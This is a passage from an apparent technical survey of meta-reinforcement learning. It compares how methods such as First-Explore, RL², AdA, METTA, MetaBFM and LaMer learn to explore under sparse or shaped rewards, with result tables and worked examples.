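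Removing MetaCURE's information bonus caused a large drop in performance. Training VariBAD's single policy on MetaCURE's exploration reward did not improve its performance, which suggests that having a separate exploration policy matters as well as the bonus. A single policy trained this way is still rewarded for gathering information in the last episode, when it should be collecting task reward.

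### When exploring costs reward

DREAM and MetaCURE set aside episodes for exploration. If every episode counts toward the return, exploration can reduce the reward an agent earns at first. Norman and Clune (2023) show in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that agents trained on total return can then learn not to explore at all, even in very simple tasks.

One task in First-Explore is a bandit with ten arms and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. Each of the others has a mean reward drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so trying one yields 0.5 less on average than pulling the first arm. The best of the nine gives about 1.49 on average, so the search is worthwhile for an agent that can use the result.

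Suppose that one pull reveals an arm's average reward. An agent tries all nine uncertain arms and then, for each of the remaining 91 pulls, chooses the best one with probability p and otherwise one of the nine at random. Its expected total reward is 91 × 1.49p, compared with 50 for always pulling the safe arm, so exploring gives a higher return only if p is above 0.37. An untrained agent's p is far lower, so exploring reduces its return and meta-training leads it to stop exploring. It then can't learn to use what exploring reveals, so p never rises.

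Norman and Clune's method, First-Explore, removes this cost from the explorer's training signal. Training on one task works as follows.

1. The explorer runs an episode, which goes into the agent's memory.
2. The exploiter, with access to that memory, runs an episode of its own. This episode does not go into the memory.
3. The two policies repeat these steps until the trial ends.
4. If the exploiter's return equals or exceeds the best so far in the trial, the meta-learner trains the exploiter to imitate that episode.
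5. If the return is strictly higher than the best so far, the meta-learner also trains the explorer to imitate the episode it ran just before.

The explorer thus gets credit for what the exploiter gains, and its own losses do not matter during training. After training, the experimenters try different numbers of exploration episodes before switching to exploitation and keep the number that gives the highest total return. At meta-testing, rewards from the exploration episodes count in full toward the total return.

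A second task has ten episodes of nine steps each in a dark nine-by-nine grid with eight hidden objects. Each object has a value between −4 and 2, so the first visit to one gives an average reward of −1. One object in three is positive, with an average value of 1, so an agent that returns to an object only if its value is positive gains 1/3 on average in each later episode. On average, it needs more than three such episodes to gain more than it lost on the first visit.

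In the third task, the agent has four episodes to navigate a maze using 15 distance readings. The maze has three goals, each worth 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise −1, and only the first goal the agent reaches in each episode counts. The first visit to a goal gives an average reward of −0.4. The best possible agent would average a total reward of about 0.64 over the four episodes.

The table gives total returns averaged over five training runs. Norman and Clune also tested versions of the bandit and the grid in which exploring does not require giving up reward.

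| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0.5 | 127.7 | 56.1 | not reported | not reported |
| Bandit, safe arm pays 0 | 128.4 | 117.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Grid, values from −4 to 2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Grid, values from 0 to 2 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.5 |
| Maze | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The bandit result for RL² is the clearest evidence for the explanation. Raising the safe arm's payout from 0 to 0.5 can only increase the available reward, yet RL²'s return fell by more than half. In four of five runs, RL² pulled the safe arm every time and earned exactly 50. First-Explore also outperformed two algorithms designed for bandits, including posterior sampling, which earned 123.3.

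RL² and VariBAD learned to stand still in the grid and to turn on the spot in the maze. HyperX moved more because of its novelty bonus, but in the grid it stopped exploring as the bonus faded, even when trained for ten times as long. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, agents learned to explore from return alone, but the rewards in these tasks discourage exploration before agents have learned to exploit.

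Besides its separate explorer, First-Explore has the advantages of a transformer and imitation learning, and it was ahead even where exploring didn't mean giving up reward. In the bandit, however, its lead over RL² grew from about 10 points to 72 when exploring did mean giving up reward, and differences in architecture are unlikely to explain the whole increase. Norman and Clune did not compare First-Explore with E-RL², which also ignores reward lost during exploration, though this would have tested more directly whether two policies are necessary. They argue that E-RL² would have trouble identifying which exploration episode led to a later gain.

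The explorer's training signal also depends only on the next exploitation episode. Norman and Clune illustrate the problem with someone who explores a plain for four days, starting from the centre each morning. Walking in a spiral and sweeping one quarter of the plain cover the same area on the first day. After the spiral, though, the explorer has to cross familiar ground every morning, while sweeping one quarter leaves three untouched quarters for the next three days. A reward based only on the next exploitation episode does not favour the better plan.

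Ignoring losses can also be dangerous outside a simulation. A robot chef trained this way might damage a kitchen to find out what happens, because penalties barely affect the explorer. Norman and Clune suggest adding a separate safety penalty to the explorer's training.

### Finding the first reward

None of these methods fully replaces shaping when random behaviour never succeeds. In the example of twenty two-way choices, DREAM's exploiter would receive the task's label, but the label is an arbitrary number that gives no information about the right choices. The exploiter would therefore still need about a million episodes to get its first reward. Until then, the encoder cannot learn which information the exploiter needs, so the explorer is not trained to find it.

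DREAM's favourable trial counts apply only to its explorer. In the example with eight actions and eight tasks, an exploiter that is given the label and chooses at random still needs about 174 trials to find the rewarded action in every task. In the 3D room, an untrained agent could bump into objects and learn from the result, so DREAM got the rewards it needed by chance.

First-Explore also depends on chance. In Norman and Clune's experiments, the explorer learned only from episodes that led to an exploitation return above zero, so it would get no training if every return were zero. Random agents receive plenty of rewards in all three of their tasks, although many are negative. The difficulty in these tasks is that exploring looks bad, whereas Gupta and colleagues used shaping because nothing an untrained agent did affected its reward. For harder problems, Norman and Clune propose a curriculum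 that begins with tasks an agent can solve by accident.

MetaCURE comes closest to replacing shaping because its explorer receives a bonus even before the agent has any success. Early in training, the network without the label makes larger errors than the one with it, so the bonus works roughly like curiosity and leads the explorer to unfamiliar places. The exploiter learns from the same stored experience, so it benefits from any reward the explorer finds. But if tasks differ only in their rewards and the agent has never received a reward, the two networks eventually make the same predictions and the bonus disappears.

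The MetaCURE experiments do not establish whether this early curiosity is enough for harder problems. A cheetah that stands still is within 0.5 of the target speed in one task out of six, and a walker in one out of four. In the point-robot task, the reward radius is 0.3 instead of 0.2, so covering the semicircle takes six stops instead of eight. Two other task families are more demanding because the robot must move faster than 1 to earn a reward.

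DREAM's separation could instead make shaping safer. Its exploiter is given the identity of its task, so it has no need to search and a distance reward cannot discourage it from doing so. In the three-goal example, it would go straight to the goal under either reward instead of settling for the centre. The explorer is rewarded for gathering information and does not need the shaped reward. If exploration leaves the goal uncertain, the exploiter may still compromise between possible goals. Liu and colleagues did not test DREAM with a shaped reward during meta-training and a sparse reward at meta-testing.

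DREAM and MetaCURE require task labels during training, while First-Explore does not. Labels are usually easier to provide than a shaped reward, since a factory can number its kitchens without knowing where anything is in them. Liu and colleagues gave each task in the map problem three different labels, and DREAM still explored optimally. But the agent has to meet each labelled task many times, because an arbitrary label gives it no information the first time. Norman and Clune argue that this requirement makes DREAM hard to use when every training environment is new, and prevents it from applying skills learned on easy tasks to harder ones during training.

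### Separate signals since 2025

*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) keeps a separate exploration signal but changes what the explorer has to achieve. The agent only has to name a correct answer, such as which arm of a bandit is best or what a mostly hidden image shows. An inference network learns to predict the answer from the data collected so far. When the number of queries is fixed, the explorer is rewarded only at the end, with the probability that the network assigns to its best guess. When the agent can choose when to stop, it receives a reward of −1 for each query and a weighted reward for the final probability.

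On the bus problem, an ideal network's best guess would have a 1/24 chance of being right at the start, then 1/6, 1/2 and 1 after one, two and three rides. Russo and colleagues prove that, given the exact probabilities, maximising this final reward gives the highest possible chance of a correct answer. Their trained agents performed comparably to adaptive algorithms designed for such problems. The method avoids the search for a first success because naming an answer requires no physical skill, but training requires the true answers.

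Work on language-model agents has adopted similar methods. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (2026) optionally sets the rewards of chosen exploration episodes to zero in the gradient, as E-RL² does. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) alternates between two kinds of training step. One rewards the agent for covering checkpoints in its environment, and the other rewards it for completing tasks. The coverage reward provides a training signal before the agent can complete any tasks, but unlike DREAM's reward, it does not depend on whether the information the agent finds will be useful.

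For robots with many joints, the circular problem begins with learning to move. *Knowledge Reutilization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that early exploration often fails because the robot's motion is unstable, so the agent never collects the experience it needs to infer the task. The method therefore uses a curriculum to train a separate low-level controller for each robot until the robot can walk stably and cover the distances it is given. A shared high-level policy then infers the task and directs the controller. Random exploration reaches much further this way, but the controllers still need their own training reward.

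## Mazes, Alchemy and XLand: training on the task's own reward with large budgets

Gupta and colleagues' other suggestion was to collect far more experience without adding any extra reward. In the example of twenty two-way choices, random behaviour succeeds about once in a million episodes, and each further choice halves that rate, so a thousand times more experience makes up for only ten more choices. A large budget can therefore replace shaping only if untrained agents already succeed occasionally, or if something else brings success within their reach. The relevant experiments used between about a million and a hundred billion time steps, and the larger budgets did not always produce better exploration.

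### RL²: a memory that lasts the whole trial

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) introduced the recurrent agent that MAESN and many other papers later used for comparison. At each step, its network receives the new observation, the previous action, the reward for that action and a flag that marks the end of an episode. From these inputs and its hidden state, a list of 256 numbers, the network computes the next action and a new hidden state. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task and resets when the task changes.

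The network's weights stay fixed during a trial, so the agent must store what it learns about the task in its hidden state. Between batches of trials, TRPO adjusts the weights to increase the total discounted reward over a whole trial, so exploration is reinforced only through the reward it leads to.

An early result showed that this objective can be right and still be hard to optimise. On bandits with 5 to 50 arms, RL² mostly did about as well as hand-designed algorithms. In the hardest setting, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 438.9 on average, compared with 463.7 for the Gittins index, which is Bayes-optimal for a closely related problem. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to copy the Gittins index's choices, it matched the index's score. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than the one TRPO had found by maximising return.

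### A maze small enough to solve by accident

In the sparse-reward experiment, the agent searched a maze for a red target, using small first-person images. It earned 1 for reaching the target and lost 0.001 for hitting a wall and 0.04 at every time step. The training mazes measured 5 by 5 cells, and each trial had two episodes of up to 250 steps. Duan and colleagues used 1,000 combinations of layout and target for training and another 1,000 for testing.

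The step penalty carries no information about where the target is. The agent loses 10 points in any episode without success, wherever it went, apart from at most 0.25 for wall collisions, while an episode that ends at the target after 50 steps totals −1. The agent therefore scores higher for reaching the target sooner, but not for getting closer to it in a failed episode. It also loses as many points standing still as searching, so it gains nothing by giving up exploration, which agents did in Norman and Clune's tasks.

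Duan and colleagues do not report how often an untrained agent found the target, but it probably did so regularly, given the sizes of the mazes and training batches. A maze has at most 24 cells besides the starting one. If an agent moving randomly enters only two new cells per episode, it reaches a randomly placed target about once in twelve episodes. Each TRPO update used 50,000 time steps, or at least 200 episodes, so it would include about 17 successes. TRPO could therefore learn from every batch, over as many as 5,000 updates and 250 million steps.

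The trained agent found the target in 99.3% of first episodes in new mazes. When it succeeded, it took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, so it was using what it had learned. In 9 by 9 mazes, with four times as many steps allowed, it still succeeded in 97.1% of first episodes, and the average length of successful episodes fell from 180.1 steps in the first to 151.8 in the second. It sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

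These figures come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly with the network's initial weights. So even in a small maze, enough successes to learn from did not guarantee good exploration. The experiment does avoid one difficulty that RL² faced in the MAESN comparison, because the network receives the same kind of rewards as input in meta-testing as in training.

### Alchemy: plenty of reward, little learning

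DeepMind's researchers later built *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), a game in which rewards are frequent but a high score requires working out hidden rules. In each episode, the player gets three stones, twelve potions and a cauldron. Dipping a stone in a potion can change the stone's size, colour or shape, and therefore its value, which is −3, −1, 1 or 15 points. The player collects that value only by dropping the stone into the cauldron.

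A trial consists of ten one-minute episodes with the same "chemistry", the set of rules for what each potion does to each stone. (Wang and colleagues use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.) There are 167,424 chemistries, but they have much in common. The eight possible kinds of stone correspond to the corners of a cube, and each colour of potion moves stones along the cube's edges in one direction. Potions come in fixed pairs with opposite effects, so a player who has seen what the red potion does knows what the green one does. An agent that had learned these regularities would need only a few experiments in each new trial.

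The experimenters trained two agents for 20 billion steps: V-MPO, with a transformer memory, and IMPALA, with a recurrent one. They also trained V-MPO on a symbolic version of the task, where the agent receives a list of stones and potions instead of images, and acts by choosing a stone and a container instead of moving a hand. At 200 steps per trial, 20 billion steps make 100 million trials, but the paper reports a billion. By either count, the agent encountered each chemistry hundreds of times on average.

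For comparison, Wang and colleagues programmed an "ideal observer", which keeps an exact belief over all chemistries and plans to the end of the current episode. They also programmed a random rule, which dips each stone in turn in random potions until it is worth 15 points. The table gives average scores over 1,000 test trials.

| Player | Score |
|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 284.4 |
| V-MPO, 3D version | 156.2 |
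| V-MPO, symbolic version | 155.4 |
| Random rule | 145.7 |
| IMPALA, 3D version | 140.2 |

The best trained agent scored only about 10 points more than the random rule. It used no fewer potions in the tenth episode than in the first, whereas the ideal observer used fewer once it had identified the chemistry. The agent's dipping revealed enough for an ideal observer to work out most of the rules, but the agent had not learned to use that information.

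The 3D version used shaping, as neither agent could score above zero when trained from scratch. The experimenters first trained agents on a single fixed chemistry, with an extra reward for each use of a potion. These agents then served as teachers, and the new agents were penalised when their action probabilities differed from the teacher's. For V-MPO, the penalty ended after 500 million steps, or 2.5% of training. V-MPO ended with the same score as in the symbolic version, where it had no shaping and no teacher, so shaping helped the agents start handling stones and potions but did not help them infer the chemistry.

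### Samples or signal

A shortage of rewards cannot explain the result, because even an agent that understands nothing collects reward steadily. The random rule scores the equivalent of about ten top-value stones per trial, and the ideal observer about nineteen. More training might still have helped, but Wang and colleagues found changes that helped with the same training budget.

In the symbolic version of Alchemy, V-MPO scored nearly as well as the ideal observer when its inputs included the true chemistry. It also improved greatly when it received the ideal observer's belief instead, which contains only what the agent could have worked out from its own experience. With that input, it used fewer potions as the trial went on. The agent could therefore plan when it knew the chemistry. In the 3D version, the same inputs helped less until the agent also received the symbolic description of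 the stones and potions.

Their other change was to have the network also predict, during training only, how many stones had each visible feature and how many potions there were of each colour. In the symbolic version, this alone brought V-MPO close to the ideal observer's score. The correct answers added no new information, since the observation already lists every stone and potion, but they provided a training signal at every step. This evidently led the network to represent the stones and potions in a form it could reason with. Predicting the chemistry itself helped less, perhaps because it is about as hard as playing the game well.

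Twenty billion steps of experience therefore contained enough information to learn the game, but the return was too weak a signal to extract it. As in DREAM's test with the sign, two abilities raise the score only when the agent has both. An agent that remembers a little more about the potions but cannot yet use that knowledge to plan scores about the same as before.

Auxiliary predictions have an advantage over shaped rewards here. Like MELD's prediction of the shaped reward, they do not enter the return, so they do not reward one strategy over another. Wang and colleagues analysed only one agent in depth and searched only coarsely for good settings, so their result does not rule out another algorithm learning the game from return alone.

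### XLand: a task pool too large to visit

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) provides the best-known evidence that meta-RL can work at scale without shaping. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) in XLand 2.0, a family of simulated 3D worlds with some mechanics inspired by Alchemy.

A goal in XLand might be to hold a black cube. If none exists at the start, the agent has to make one using production rules. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a purple cube, a rule might make both vanish and new objects appear. The training tasks require one to four rules in sequence, and they also contain useless objects and dead-end rules that can destroy something the agent needs. Some rules are partly or completely hidden. Unlike MAESN's robots, the agent receives a description of the goal, so it knows what counts as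 success but has to discover how to achieve it.

The agent receives a fixed reward for every frame in which the goal holds, and zero otherwise. It therefore gets more reward for satisfying the goal early, but if it never does, it can't learn from the reward how close it came. Bauer and colleagues used no shaping rewards for AdA or for the smaller agent that served as its teacher.

The rules and goals allow more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, from which the experimenters drew a pool of 25 billion by combining 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters, 169 million of them in its transformer memory. It trained for 100 billion steps, after its teacher had trained for 25 billion. Training both took about five weeks on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and AdA was still improving at the end. An episode lasts at least 75 steps, so even in 100 billion steps AdA could train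 on at most about 5% of the pool.

With more episodes to practise, AdA improved on more than 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks from the same distribution. It tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated that combination more efficiently. Bauer and colleagues also tested AdA and 100 human players on 30 tasks they had designed by hand. The median scores of both rose over a similar number of episodes.

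However, AdA scored the same in the first episode whether it had one episode or eight, although it observed how many remained. Giving up early reward for information may not have been worthwhile in these tasks. Bauer and colleagues also suggest that training may have discouraged it, because every episode's reward counted and later rewards were discounted. AdA is therefore good evidence that agents can learn to experiment from sparse reward, but it provides no evidence that they learn to sacrifice reward to do so.

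### A filter for solvable tasks

Bauer and colleagues expected most tasks drawn at random from the pool to be too hard or too easy for AdA to learn from, so they tested two automatic curricula for selecting its training tasks instead.

In the simpler one, which they call no-op filtering, the current agent plays ten episodes of a newly drawn task, and a policy that does nothing plays another ten. The task enters training only if

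1. doing nothing does not score too well,
2. the agent reaches 40% of the maximum duration of reward in no more than five of its ten episodes,
3. the agent's results differ enough from those of doing nothing, and
4. the agent's own scores vary by at least 1% of the duration.

The last condition excludes every task in which the agent earned no reward ten times in a row. Such tasks give a policy gradient no learning signal, so the filter limits training to tasks where good attempts already earn more reward than bad ones.

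An invented example shows how this filter produces a curriculum. Suppose an agent triggers each production rule independently with probability p, so it solves a one-rule task with probability p and a four-rule task with probability p⁴. Suppose also that every success lasts long enough to pass the 40% mark. The table gives the probability that each kind of task passes the filter.

| Chance of triggering a rule | One-rule task enters training | Four-rule task enters training |
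|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 37% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 24% |

An agent thus trains almost entirely on short tasks at first and on long ones once it is competent, although nobody has sorted the tasks by difficulty. In the experiment, tasks with few rules dominated early training, and the average complexity rose as the agent improved.

The other curriculum, prioritised level replay (PLR), keeps an archive of 1,000 tasks and replaces the least useful one whenever it finds a better one. Its measure of usefulness is the average size of

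| rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ) |

in the last episode of a trial, where V is the agent's own estimate of future reward. The measure is large when the agent does better or worse than it expected. For a task that the agent never solves and has learned to expect nothing from, it is near zero. It is also small for a task whose rewards the agent can predict exactly.

### Volume, order and memory

At the same number of training steps, both curricula gave far better results than drawing tasks uniformly, in the first episode as well as in later ones. PLR did best, especially when the agent had many episodes to adapt. Both curricula also beat uniform sampling at equal computation, which matters because the filter runs twenty episodes on every candidate task. The amount of training alone therefore does not explain AdA's success. Ordering the tasks so that the agent can sometimes succeed partly replaces a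 shaped reward.

The experiments don't show whether uniform sampling would have caught up given a larger budget. In a pool like XLand's, it probably would have made some progress, because a random draw includes short tasks that an agent can solve by accident early in training. A pool of only four-rule tasks would have left both curricula with almost nothing to select at the start. The curriculum therefore needs a pool that contains a gradual path from easy tasks to hard ones.

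Agents trained for the same number of steps did better with a pool of 25 billion tasks than with one of 200 million, particularly on the tasks they found hardest. Increasing model size kept helping when the worlds varied, but when the experimenters replaced them with a single empty room, transformers with more than 42 million parameters performed worse than smaller ones.

Whether the agent adapted at all depended on its memory architecture. Bauer and colleagues trained three networks of equal size for 50 billion steps each on the same task pool with the same filter. A plain recurrent network of the kind used in RL² did not learn to adapt. The same network with attention over its past activations did nearly as well as the transformer, which performed best. As in Alchemy, an agent could train on billions of steps of suitable experience without learning to use it.

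Larger transformers did better, especially with more episodes to adapt, but only if they began training by imitating a teacher. The experimenters trained transformers of 23 million and 265 million parameters from scratch on a mixture of one-player and two-player tasks. After 22 billion frames, the larger one was much worse. When both imitated a 23-million-parameter teacher for the first 4 billion frames, the larger one was clearly better. Imitation helped even when the student and teacher were the same size and the teacher's experience was counted as part of the student's.

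All these comparisons use a single training run per setting, because the experimenters saw little variation between runs. None includes an agent with a shaped reward, so we can't tell from them what AdA gained or lost by not using one. AdA still took design work, but the effort went into tasks instead of rewards. Grigsby and colleagues describe it as a rare exception in a field of toy problems, and say it required a team of developers to adapt a commercial game engine.

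### When return alone is enough

If agents can learn to explore without large budgets, small experiments should show what conditions they need. *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* proposes three: the same task must recur so that information stays useful, the agent must remember earlier episodes, and training must credit early actions with later rewards. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards.

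They used a three-armed bandit and Frozen Lake, a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole. The only reward in Frozen Lake is 1/t for reaching the goal in t steps. After each episode, a new task begins with probability 1/n, so each task lasts n episodes on average. Scores in the table are scaled so that random actions score 0 and an agent that knows the task scores 1.

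| Episodes per task (average) | Memory, in tokens | Bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1,024 | 0.04 | −0.05 |
| 30 | 256 | 0.79 | 0.12 |
| 30 | 64 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The agent did no better than chance when every episode had a new task, and its score on Frozen Lake collapsed when its memory was too short to hold earlier episodes. Bandit episodes take up fewer tokens, so the bandit score collapsed only when the memory was down to 32 tokens.

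The third condition turned out to be less strict. The experimenters set the discount between episodes to zero, so training gave an action no credit for anything after the current episode. On the bandit, this made no noticeable difference. The agent's choices varied when it had little evidence and settled as evidence accumulated, much as they would under posterior sampling. On Frozen Lake, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.41. Some exploration can therefore be a by-product of uncertainty, but the agent explored better when training rewarded it for later gains.

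All the training data came from random actions, so the experiment tests what can be learned from chance successes alone. These were enough for a small grid, but would not be for a task that random actions almost never solve. The paper's three conditions are therefore not sufficient unless the training data also contain some successes.

### METTA: a sparse maze on a small budget

Najar and colleagues used the task's own reward on a harder problem with far less experience. In their PointMaze environment, a 7 by 7 maze, the agent earns 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere, in both meta-training and meta-testing. The shortest path from start to goal is at least 10 steps, and each trial has ten episodes of up to 500 steps. There were 100 training tasks and 24 test tasks, with different starts and goals.

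The METTA agent has two kinds of memory. Within an episode, a small network stores experience in its own weights, which it updates at every timestep with a gradient step on a prediction error computed from the agent's latest input. These updates continue during meta-testing and, unlike MAESN's gradient steps, still change the agent when every reward is zero. At the end of each episode, METTA saves a summary, and in later episodes an attention layer picks out the relevant summaries.

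Najar and colleagues compared how METTA and two transformer agents explored after 1.5 million steps of training. In the table, overlap is the number of places visited in both of two consecutive episodes, divided by the number visited in at least one of them.

| Agent | Share of maze visited | Overlap | Steps before success or time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 79% | 195 |
| TrMRL | 33% | 100% | 373 |
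| ECET | 25% | 94% | 427 |

TrMRL retraced the same places in every episode. But both transformer agents averaged fewer than the 500 steps allowed, so they too must have reached the goal and received some reward in some episodes. Much of the difference in the table is therefore probably due to memory. Low overlap is an imperfect measure of good exploration, since an agent that has found the goal should repeat its route. METTA's lower overlap is stronger evidence because METTA also finished much sooner.

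Switching off the weight changes within episodes, which act as METTA's memory, greatly reduced its success on new PointMaze tasks, where the agent has to gather evidence by searching. It made little difference on ML10, a set of robot-arm tasks in which the agent can see its goal.

AdA trained for more than 60,000 times as many steps as METTA. Its tasks were also far more varied, so the two budgets are not directly comparable, but METTA shows that meta-training on a sparse reward does not always require an enormous budget. However, METTA's maze is small enough for agents to find the goal without help, and Najar and colleagues did not test how much a distance reward would have helped.

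### Goals that the agent sets itself

A curriculum can also do without at least some of the designer's tasks. In zero-shot RL, an agent first learns to pursue many objectives without any task reward, then works out which one applies when it meets a new task. Grigsby and colleagues' method, MetaBFM, combines this with meta-RL.

The agent learns a list of features φ(s) for each state s. Every vector z then defines an objective, with the reward

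r_z(s) = φ(s)·z,

and the policy trains on many values of z. In common practice, those values come from the features of states that the agent has recently visited, so each one amounts roughly to a goal of returning to such a state. As in relabelling, these goals lie where the agent has already been, and training has a signal from the beginning even if no task has yet given any reward.

On a new task, the agent chooses the z that best fits the rewards it has observed, by minimising

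Σᵢ (rᵢ − φ(sᵢ)·z)².

If every observed reward is zero, z = 0 fits perfectly and all behaviour looks equally good. The method can learn skills without reward, but it still needs a first reward to select one. This explains why the exploration setting of MetaBFM helped when test rewards were sparse.

Fitting z makes the agent less dependent on the reward it saw in training, which matters when designers train on one reward and test on another. In one experiment, Grigsby and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker in 10,000 variants of its body and surroundings, with only a reward for walking forwards. At meta-testing, they introduced rewards for walking backwards, crouching, and walking in a crouch, which an ordinary meta-RL agent failed to follow. MetaBFM kept improving for many more episodes than the two per trial it had trained on, as long as it fitted z instead of following rewards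 the way it had learned to in training. But on the original walking reward, fitting z did noticeably worse than ordinary meta-RL.

These tests change which behavior is rewarded but not how often reward arrives, so they support only the general point that an agent can adapt to a reward it never trained on. MetaBFM also failed on five kinds of robot-arm task that it had not trained on, whichever way it used reward. For that benchmark, the experimenters began with recorded experience from a meta-RL agent that had already trained for several days, so MetaBFM did not have to find the first successes itself.

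Other work removes task rewards from meta-training altogether. Grigsby and colleagues include Octavio Pappalardo's 2026 paper *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* in this group. It pre-trains adaptive policies on goals the agent sets itself. These goals can stay close to what the agent can do, like the tasks that passed AdA's filter, but they don't have to be chosen from a pool of 25 billion tasks. If the goals come only from states the agent has visited, however, training on them has the same difficulty with tasks such as opening a drawer as relabelling does.

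## Language-model agents: dense training signals and pass-or-fail tests

A language model can adapt to a task without changing its weights, as RL²'s recurrent network does, because the text it has read and written so far serves as its memory. Researchers who train language models with RL face the same choice between sparse and shaped rewards. In a mathematics problem, a game or a shopping request, the sparse reward is for a correct answer or a finished job, and the shaped reward gives credit for intermediate steps. Tests usually count only final success.

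Many of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely. If one attempt in a group of eight receives a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the average is 1/8, so the success gets a weight of +7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the group produces no update.

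The robots in the earlier experiments started from random behaviour, whereas a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text and can often solve some of its training problems before RL begins. Sparse rewards are therefore less likely to stall its training, and researchers add intermediate rewards mainly to speed up learning or change how the model searches.

### A bonus for better guesses

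*Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies meta-RL to a single long answer. It divides the model's reasoning into segments and treats each one as an episode. A new segment starts where the model writes something like "Wait" or "Alternatively". A failed approach in an early segment can still help the model succeed in a later one.

The research began with a weakness in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on outcome rewards. In answers with more than forty segments of reasoning, the model's accuracy did not improve steadily as segments were added. Stopping it earlier and taking a majority vote over several quick answers often worked better. An outcome reward does little to correct this, because it gives the same credit to every segment of a successful answer, including those that contributed nothing.

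Qu and colleagues therefore add a progress bonus. Let J be the probability that the model answers correctly if it has to stop reasoning and give its best guess. The bonus for a segment is

J after the segment − J before the segment.

Suppose J is 0.2 after the first segment, 0.5 after the second and 0.4 after the third. The second segment then earns +0.3 and the third −0.1. Estimating J requires many extra samples from the model and problems whose answers a program can check, but nobody has to define a distance to the solution.

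Over a whole answer, these bonuses telescope to the final J minus the initial J. The final J is the probability of success, so the total bonus favours the same behaviour as the outcome reward, whereas an arbitrary potential left over at the end might not.

This argument does not fully cover the training objective, because the bonus credits each segment only for its own change in J. For example, a segment in which the agent abandons a plausible guess might lower J from 0.5 to 0.4 but make a later rise to 0.9 possible. Its bonus is −0.1, so only the outcome reward can credit it for the later gain.

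In the RL experiments, the program cuts an answer at a random point and samples two sets of completions. In one set the model must answer at once, and in the other it continues reasoning. The model earns a bonus if continuing succeeds more often than stopping. This bonus measures intermediate progress, but the program adds it to the reward only at the end of the answer.

The bonus affects only training. The model never receives it as an input, and the tests score final answers. Qu and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters and tested them on five sets of problems, including two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table gives average accuracy on the five sets.

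| Further training | DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 44.9% |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 55.0% | 46.0% |
| Outcome reward and length penalty | 50.8% | not reported |
| Outcome reward and progress bonus | 55.9% | 47.1% |

Qu and colleagues correctly describe the improvement as two to three times that from outcome rewards alone, but both improvements are small, and the bonus adds only about one percentage point to the outcome-only result. The largest difference on a single test was 2.7 points on AIME 2024, which is less than one extra problem solved out of 30 per attempt.

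The bonus had a larger effect on efficiency. Models trained with it used their tokens 1.2 to 1.6 times more efficiently than models trained on outcomes alone. They also needed more computation in training, and the comparison did not adjust for this. A dense training signal can therefore improve performance on a pass-or-fail test, though the outcome-only models could learn without it.

### Several attempts at the same game

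*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LaMer, a method that gives the model up to three attempts at the same task and trains it on the results of all of them. A successful attempt earns 10 and a failed one earns 0, with no credit for intermediate steps. The attempts stop as soon as one succeeds.

The return that LaMer assigns to an action at step t of attempt n is

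Gₜ(n) = gₜ(n) + δ g₀(n+1) + δ² g₀(n+2) + …,

where gₜ(n) is the discounted reward still to come in the same attempt, g₀(m) is the full return of a later attempt m, and δ is the discount between attempts. The default value of δ is 0.6. If only the third attempt succeeds, and we ignore discounting within attempts, actions in the second attempt get a credit of 6 and actions in the first get 3.6. Training on separate attempts would give them no credit.

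The size of δ affects whether exploring is worthwhile. Suppose success is worth 10, a direct attempt succeeds half the time, and a failed one reveals nothing useful. The agent could instead use its first attempt only to gather information and then be certain to succeed on the second. With δ = 0.6, up to three direct attempts are worth 5 + 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.36 × 1.25 = 6.95 on average, while exploring first is worth 6. With δ = 0.9, the values are about 8.3 and 9, so exploring is better. In the experiments, intermediate values of δ such as 0.6 worked best in two of the three environments, while MineSweeper benefited from a larger value such as 0.9.

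The model adapts between attempts by writing text. After a failure, it writes a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt, then reads both along with a record of its earlier attempts. During training, the reflection receives the reward from the next attempt. At test time, the weights stay fixed.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks. In Sokoban the agent pushes boxes onto targets, in MineSweeper it opens cells without hitting hidden mines, and in Webshop it looks for a product that fits a description. The strongest comparison method was GiGPO, a relative of GRPO that trains on separate attempts. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one or three attempts.

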